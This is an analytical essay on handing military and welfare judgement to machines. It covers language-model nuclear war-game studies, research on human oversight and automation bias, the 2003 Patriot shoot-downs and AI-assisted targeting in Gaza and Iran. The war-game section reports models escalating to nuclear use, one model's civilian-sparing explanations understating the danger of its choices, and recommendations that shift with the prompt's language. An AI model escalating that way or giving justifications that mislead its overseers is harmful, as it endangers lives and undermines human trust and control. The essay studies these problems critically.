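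The first step, listing the options, already involves judgement, because a commander cannot choose an option that the software never listed. If the list for a suspicious vehicle contains only "strike now" and "strike later", much of the judgement has been made before anyone assigns a value. DeWees and colleagues partly recognise this, since they want developers to show that the lists do not favour wanton destruction. An officer who may add options has much more control than one who may only choose from the list.

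### Setting the costs in advance

A commander can weigh F against M before the moment of firing. Armies already settle some judgements this way in rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force. DeWees and colleagues would go further by writing the commander's values into the software as numbers. In their example, destroying an enemy aircraft carrier is worth 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet costs 500. A commander who accepts these values should be indifferent between sinking one carrier with no losses and sinking two while losing two jets, since both score 1,000 points. If she strongly prefers one of them, her numbers are wrong and she has to adjust them before the machine acts on them.

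This has advantages. The commander can think while she is not under fire, lawyers and superiors can examine the numbers, and the system can then work at machine speed. After a bad strike, investigators can see what value she gave to civilian lives, which few officers now write down. DeWees and colleagues admit that the method fails if leaders refuse to state such values openly. Many probably would refuse, since a document that assigns points to a bystander's life would be hard to defend publicly.

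Numbers fixed in advance suit some decisions far better than others. For a ship on an empty sea, facing an object approaching at several times the speed of sound, F is low and M is enormous, and both will be much the same tomorrow. In a city, F depends on who is in the street, whether peace talks opened that morning, and whether the district has already lost people to a mistaken strike. A designer can add rules only for the factors that somebody thought of.

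Fixed rules are also easier to exploit. An enemy who learns that the system never fires when its confidence is below 0.9 can add just enough camouflage to keep it at 0.85. The army can respond by reviewing its thresholds often and by letting the system act alone only within a small area and for a short period. Within those limits, a person still makes the judgement, but makes it in advance and for many cases at once.

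### Learning the costs from past decisions

If commanders will not write down their values, a program might infer them from their past decisions. For example, if commanders in thousands of cases usually approved strikes when the probability that the target was a launcher was above 0.9, the program could calculate that they treated a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed launcher.

A decision reflects both what the officer valued and what she believed. Suppose she held fire when the program reported a 0.8 chance that the target was a launcher. If she trusted that figure, she must have thought a wrongful strike at least four times as bad as a missed launcher. If she distrusted the program and put the chance at 0.4, she could have held fire while thinking a wrongful strike slightly less bad than a miss. The record is the same in both cases, so a program that infers her values from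 it will get them wrong if it assumes the wrong belief.

It may also copy values she should not have had. The British medical school's admissions program reproduced its board's prejudice very accurately. If an army trained a system on strikes from a campaign with loose rules, the system would apply those rules, possibly years after the army's leaders had rejected them.

For frequent decisions that several people have reviewed, such as whether a late claim form deserves leniency, a program that learns from past decisions could still work well. It might be fairer than letting each claim depend on one caseworker's mood. But the program predicts what officials would decide, and its prediction becomes the office's judgement only when somebody with authority adopts it and accepts responsibility for the result. In the Georgia Tech release, Lindsay leaves open when people will automate judgement,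 or whether parts of it cannot be automated.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models complicate the distinction between prediction and judgement because they produce arguments about values as readily as facts. If a model is asked whether to strike the launcher beside the school, its answer will cover the children, the law and the danger of letting the launcher go, and may be better than a tired staff officer's. If its answers are consistent, the model might seem to be exercising judgement. Researchers have tested this consistency by putting models into imaginary crises.

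*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. In the first, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations and found that most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

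In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action from 30 options, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Small random accidents sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more violent one. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

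| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule escalated nuclear choices that were extreme but short of all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Because the levels form a single scale, a model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic strike would count as past the tactical level without having used a weapon.

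Two other results are harder to dismiss. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, mostly through restraint, but won six of eight with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, someone who had watched only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 a cautious adviser.

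GPT-5.2 also produced moral reasoning while it escalated. When it chose a nuclear campaign on the last turn of one game, it wrote that the strikes would avoid population centres and hit only military targets in the disputed area. The accident rule then turned the campaign into all-out war. The stated concern for civilians did affect its choice, since it stopped short of the maximum option, but an adviser who read only the explanation would have underestimated the danger.

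*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether models apply the same values when given the same facts. Nine models advised a fictional country on the last move of a board game in which it alone had nuclear weapons and its opponent could not retaliate. The instructions included nothing about civilians or ethics, and each model answered 30 times per condition. When the country was already winning and a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it chose a strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

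Poor translation does not explain the gap between English and Japanese, because the gap appeared even when the instructions stayed in English. In runs where the strike was unnecessary, the model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese. Claude Sonnet also launched less often when its reasoning contained moral words. In the ordinary English runs of that scenario, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs with such words and 11 of the 17 without them. Touchent chose the list of words after reading the answers and cannot tell whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint. The effect also varied between languages. In the same scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese than in English but every time in French and Portuguese.

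The probability and the consequences in the decision rule were fixed, so a model with settled values for F and M should have given the same answer in every language. People are inconsistent too, and DeWees and colleagues note that just rewording a choice changes how much risk people will take. But a government can ask a general to explain and defend her values and can hold her to them next time, whereas a model's values may change when someone translates the prompt.

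Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran the largest test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In crises, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs but not in others. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation. A stricter setting would probably have produced more agreement, but that would not show that the repeated answer was right.

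The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on added sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, because states have different doctrines, and the models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Restraint in a crisis did not extend to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

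The list of options also shaped the answers. The original question on arms control allowed only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. A ministry that gave a model only the original two options would not find out that the model would have proposed a third.

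GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's board game, reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, and chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the crisis questions of Jensen and colleagues. These figures measure different things, since a game offers many chances to escalate and a question offers only one. The experiments also rewarded different behaviour. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win and that a launch would win at once, so launching was arguably good play. None of these figures can therefore serve as an estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

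The experiments put no lives at risk, and no leader had to decide whether to believe the advice. Payne's states were fictional, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to the same questions, so they cannot say whether experts would have been more consistent. None of the three studies included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, or a model given a ministry's own documents and instructions. The researchers do not propose handing the decision to machines, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of it. Still, the experiments give a buyer good reason to test any advisory system repeatedly, in several wordings and languages, before relying on its recommendations.

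A model's arguments about values can still help the person who has to judge. They might reveal a consequence that the staff forgot, or challenge the option that everyone in the room prefers. The model does not need stable values of its own as long as a person weighs its arguments, but it does once an office treats its recommendation as the answer. Erskine and her colleagues warned of this displacement of human judgement.

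### Killing by machine

Some people hold that a person should make certain decisions to kill, however accurate machines become. DeWees and colleagues, for example, warn that an army which surrenders the choice over life and death "abdicates one's status as a moral actor". On this view, killing someone is permissible only if a person has understood that a human being will die and has accepted responsibility for the death. A machine can calculate that a strike is justified, but it cannot be ashamed of a mistake, and nobody can hold it to account. The objection concerns who decides, so it applies even when the machine's decision is correct.

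The reply is that the victims' lives matter more than the conscience of the person who kills them. Suppose human officers wrongly kill 20 civilians in every 1,000 strikes and a machine would wrongly kill 5. Insisting on a human decision would then mean 15 more wrongful deaths per 1,000 strikes, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify those deaths to the families by saying they preserved the army's moral standing. Someone who accepts the reply can still want a person to be responsible for choosing the machine, setting its limits and compensating its victims.

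This reply is strong if somebody has measured both error rates, which is as hard here as in other comparisons of people with machines. The number of wrongful deaths also depends on how often the army fires. If people cause 20 wrongful deaths per 1,000 strikes, a machine that causes 5 per 1,000 is more accurate. But if it makes strikes so cheap that the army carries out 10,000 instead of 1,000, wrongful deaths rise from 20 to 50. Deciding which deaths are wrongful also takes judgement, because a lawful attack may kill bystanders whom some people would count and others would not.

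If the moral argument is that every killing requires a person to think about the particular victim, it rules out much ordinary warfare along with autonomous weapons. A gunner who shells a map square at night knows nothing about the people in it, and a general who writes rules of engagement never considers the individuals who will die under them. If it is enough that a person chose the policy and answers for it, a commander who sets F and M in advance may meet the requirement, as DeWees and colleagues believe. Much of the disagreement is about whether responsibility for a policy can replace a decision about each death. It hardly arises when a ship's system shoots down a missile, because nobody is on board. It is sharpest when a weapon selects a particular person. The case for a human decision seems strongest there, because the choice depends on who that person is and what he is doing as well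 as on what the sensors report.

A human decision also takes time. US Central Command claimed a pace of more than 1,000 targets in a day. At that pace, a single officer deciding every strike without a break would have less than 90 seconds for each. An army that wants people to make these decisions needs more officers or fewer strikes.

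## Does a human check on the machine work?

Armies and welfare offices that want to keep people in charge usually require someone to approve what the machine proposes. This helps only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Long before machine learning reached government, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people would notice.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on research about pilots and industrial plant operators. She described designers who consider operators unreliable, automate whatever they can, and leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

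Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A plant can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Taking over from a machine is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who once ran a plant smoothly by hand may overcorrect after years of only watching it, and she has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, while an operator called in by an alarm has to act on very little information. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on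 the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to make sure those decisions are right. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

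This objection is overstated for some kinds of work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An analyst who could never search 10,000 video frames for a launcher may see at a glance whether the frame the software marked shows one. The objection is much more convincing when the operator has no quick way to test the answer, as with a prediction that a claimant will commit fraud next year.

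### How good does the reviewer have to be?

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly in a share a of cases. A reviewer rejects a share w of its wrong answers and a share c of its correct ones, and each rejection reverses the answer. The share of final answers that are right is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

This is higher than a, the machine's score without a reviewer, only if

w / c > a / (1 − a)

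To improve accuracy, a reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one if the machine is right 90% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones would raise accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but would lower it from 95% to about 93%. A reviewer who was useful when the office bought the system can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if her rejection rates stay the same.

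The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an officer can only block strikes, and a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape, the required ratio falls from 19 to about 2. The same reviewer then does more good than harm, even though she reduces the number of correct decisions. This is a good argument for giving people a veto over force even when the machine is more accurate, but they must still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones at least moderately well.

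### Experiments on people and machines deciding together

People can fail as reviewers in two opposite ways. Automation bias makes them accept wrong answers, which lowers w. They follow bad advice (errors of commission) or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust, raises c.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's advice. The paper reports every difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, so 0.5 means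 half a standard deviation.

Nearly all of those systems predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI using 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier set.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

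In both analyses, AI helped people, but a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a small gain (+0.19), which could be due to chance.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair outperformed both (+0.46), but when the AI did, the pair performed worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when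 to distrust the machine. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do better than the machine, where an office has the least reason to buy one.

These averages have weaknesses. The 2026 comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also sets the standard slightly too high when the two are close, because the higher score is partly due to luck. The experiments vary so widely that an average is a poor guide to any particular office. But the results of two largely separate sets of studies agree in direction, and an agency that has not tested its own reviewers has no good reason to assume they are an exception.

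Military evidence is much thinner. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. When the advice came from the AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with middling knowledge and 16% for those who knew most.

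Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The curve fits that explanation, but it is based on all changes of answer, including those from wrong to right. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing may reasonably take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What Is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The rates were about 8% and 18% when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences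 between the groups.

This is encouraging, but the cadets' training may not be the cause. They answered three years after the public did, and AI became much more familiar in that time. They also did far better in the practice rounds (77% right against 52%), although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were trusting a label, which would be sensible in an army whose labels are accurate.

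The reported algorithm aversion is more doubtful. Both groups supposedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to reject.

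The design probably also makes people look like better reviewers than they would be at work. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a real operator usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiment could not test errors of omission.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at the crew. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired. The object was a British Tornado jet descending towards its base, and both men on board died.

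The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between classification and destruction. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real, and the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising threats in general, with little on identifying false alarms.

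The crew also had almost no independent evidence. The software already treated the missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so it gave the crew no separate reason to believe the symbol. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without any warning to the aircrew. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace picture.

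The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower. SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* reports that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, so such an attack was unlikely. The system had no Iraq-specific data to reflect this, so in effect it did not account for the base rate, and the crew had no time to correct for it.

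The inquiry found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among the contributory factors, along with the software's criteria, the training, the missing codes, the Tornado's faulty equipment and the planning of its route. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) said that "no single cause was to blame". People decided to launch the missile, so by the usual definition a human was in the loop. Press reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" can mislead, because the term meant that it was working apart from its headquarters.

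The ministry's claim that the circumstances were unique (FlightGlobal, 2004) is hard to accept, because another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that this system too had mistaken a friendly jet for an enemy missile, and that in a third incident an American jet fired on a Patriot radar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two shoot-downs to a combination of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error that went uncaught because the organisation relied on automatic settings by default.

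Telling crews to trust their systems less would not always help. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Policies that rely on human oversight

Governments have made human oversight a main safeguard for their algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. Officials may be able to satisfy the restrictions on machine-only decisions just by signing off on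 the output. Policies that stress discretion rely on officials overriding the algorithm, which often makes decisions worse. Policies that require meaningful involvement usually require officials to understand the algorithm and not depend on it, but explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

Some of the evidence comes from real decisions. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges err in the other direction, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

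Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. A legislature that distrusts an algorithm may approve it because an official will check it, and the official then takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief's department had chosen to use the system, which he had acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

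The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* contains a related contradiction. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score, but upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentences, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some of them.

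Green's case against overrides is weaker. A judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may care more about preventing crime than its designers did, and outcome data alone cannot show who was right. That would not explain the racial gap, however. Green also acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He goes too far in concluding that an office should fix or abandon any algorithm that needs frequent overrides. The bird classifier was wrong 27% of the time, yet people who used it did better than people who didn't.

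Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. This would move the burden of proof to the people who choose the system, who can do far more about its faults than the official who checks its output. The requirement would also slow the adoption of good systems, and a public hearing would not guarantee that anyone reads the evidence.

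### When a human step makes things worse

Human involvement sometimes makes an automated system less safe. Pilots of F/A-18 jets keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses this example to argue that a person can be responsible for a system without controlling it directly, and that putting a human in the loop can create a false sense of security.

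An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes the same argument about defending computer networks. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first use by attackers fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026. If a machine can write a repair at once but must wait for a reviewer who cannot really assess it, the review delays the repair without adding protection. The argument is sound under those conditions, but the tracker does not show that human review is what slows defenders down.

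Whether waiting for human approval does more good than harm depends heavily on what share of alarms are real threats. Suppose a ship's defences raise 100 alarms, and waiting for a person's approval lets through 10% of real missiles but saves 80% of the friendly aircraft that the ship would otherwise shoot down. In a heavy attack, with 90 missiles and 10 friendly aircraft, waiting lets 9 missiles through and saves 8 aircraft. On a quiet patrol, with 10 missiles and 90 friendly aircraft, it lets 1 missile through and saves 72 aircraft. Always requiring approval will therefore be wrong in some wars, and never requiring it will be wrong on most peacetime patrols. A commander can switch between the two rules if she knows which situation she is in, but this is often hard to tell at the start of a conflict.

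Bainbridge accepted that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, but she insisted that the response be reliable, whatever the expense. If nobody could make it reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. People who argue for removing the human step on grounds of speed tend to leave out these conditions. The Patriot crew was too slow to be a good check, but a Patriot that fired automatically would also have destroyed the Tornado.

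### What makes checking work

The best-supported condition for an effective human check is independent evidence, meaning a source of information that does not share the machine's errors. A second sensor or a reviewer who reaches her own view before she sees the machine's can provide it. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision first improved the joint result, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that favours designs which make users verify the output themselves. But the reviewer does the work again, so the office saves little. It can limit the repeated work by having people decide only doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

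A related option is to divide the work so that people and machines each do the part they do better. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that divided the work this way had better results than the others. The researchers stress that this finding is exploratory, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Their 2024 analysis found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, too few to show anything.

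People need enough time to read the evidence before they can weigh it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could combine less time with poorer images, so the effect of haste can't be separated out. More time also does little for someone who has lost the skill to use it. To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge recommended letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Her recommendation follows from what psychologists know about skills, but she did not report a trial of it.

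Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, but it achieves little alone. Judges already have it and often use it badly. It helps even less when reviewers don't understand what they are approving. The Cipher Brief reports that Microsoft had engineers in China maintain American government cloud systems and hired less skilled "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the changes for them. The escorts often did not understand the changes, so their power to refuse gave little protection.

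Reviewers should do better if they know where the machine tends to fail, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. A Patriot crew that had practised on aircraft the software mistook for missiles might have recognised the Tornado. The experiments suggest that explanations are a poor substitute for knowing where the machine fails. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. An explanation may help a weak performer do better and still leave her unable to tell when the machine is wrong.

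Finally, an office can measure how often its reviewers override the machine, but the overall rate reveals little. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the machine is really making the decisions, but a 2% override rate could also mean that reviewers catch nearly every error of an excellent system. The office needs to measure separately how often reviewers reject wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. To do this, it could ask experienced staff to decide 1,000 randomly chosen cases without seeing the machine's answers. If the machine is wrong in 5% of them, that gives 50 errors, enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about 14 percentage points.

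## What have armed forces already handed to machines?

Based on official statements, leaks and wreckage, machines now do much of the work of sorting intelligence and suggesting targets for armed forces, and they fire some defensive weapons automatically. Outsiders have to rely on these sources because armed forces rarely publish how often their reviewers catch a machine's errors. There is much less evidence for claims that weapons have chosen their own targets and killed people.

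### Sorting intelligence

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for objects of interest. The software company Palantir's Maven Smart System now does much more. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war", a map with dots that show what is at each place and whether it is friendly. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the system combines more than 150 data inputs.

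In February 2024, the US military said publicly for the first time that machine learning had helped pick targets for particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war. American forces had just struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify them. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites.

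According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, while human analysts identified 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Palantir has changed the software since, so these figures may not describe the version the US used in Iran in 2026.

One of the clearer benefits of AI reported from Iran was faster threat warnings for aircrews, a task separate from choosing targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the slower warning could easily arrive too late. The times are the commander's own figures, but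 the task suits a machine well because a false alarm usually leads only to a detour.

### Recommending targets in Gaza

Other systems go beyond sorting and recommend targets. The Washington Institute names two Israeli ones, Gospel and Lavender. The most detailed public account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

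The officers said the army had checked several hundred of these names and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database and maintains that people identify and approve the targets. Both accounts include a person in the process but differ on what that person did. Twenty seconds is not enough to identify a target independently. Logs of how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the public has only the conflicting accounts of the officers and the army.

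### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Central Command claimed that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* relays an account by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that Maven also picked the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted attack plans.

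One reviewer working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a pause has about 86 seconds for each. If k teams share the targets and work around the clock for d days, they have 86.4 × k × d seconds per target.

| Time available for 1,000 targets | 1 team | 10 teams | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 4 days | 6 minutes | 58 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 30 days | 43 minutes | 7.2 hours | 36 hours |

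Officials disagree about which row is closest to the truth. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "months and in some cases years" of planning had gone into the target set, according to The Sentinel's *US Strikes 1,000+ Iran Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. But officials told Bloomberg that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Both accounts can be right if the list was old and the final checks were rushed.

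The slower pace after the first day is consistent with planners having prepared most of the target list in advance. Fox News' *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* implies about 350 targets a day on the second and third days, and the total of 13,000 in 38 days implies about 320 a day after the first. The first day's count could also be higher because a larger force took part in the opening wave. Nobody has published how many targets were ready beforehand, how many people reviewed them, or how many of Maven's suggestions they rejected. The 86 seconds is therefore the extreme case, and the real average was probably longer.

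Some reviews may be very short, whatever the average. In Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, describes a continuing hunt for mobile missile launchers. Planners can spend weeks on a headquarters building, but a launcher may drive away within minutes, so its reviewers have little time, however many there are.

### The school in Minab

The first day's targets included an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so the best account of what went wrong is Bloomberg's, which draws on more than two dozen current and former officials.

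The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by about 2017 and a football field a year later, The Free Press Journal reports. An American analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then cleared the proposed target. Like the Patriot crew in 2003, they seem to have had little evidence independent of the label they were checking. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at recent images.

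AI's role is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the failure. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) blames the Pentagon in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She recalls two earlier American strikes, one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

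People made the original error, and no evidence suggests that Maven decided to attack a school. But if staff expected Maven to catch old data, they had handed it a task that nobody had assigned to it and that its maker says it was not responsible for. That is a form of automation bias, which we overlook if we blame only people.

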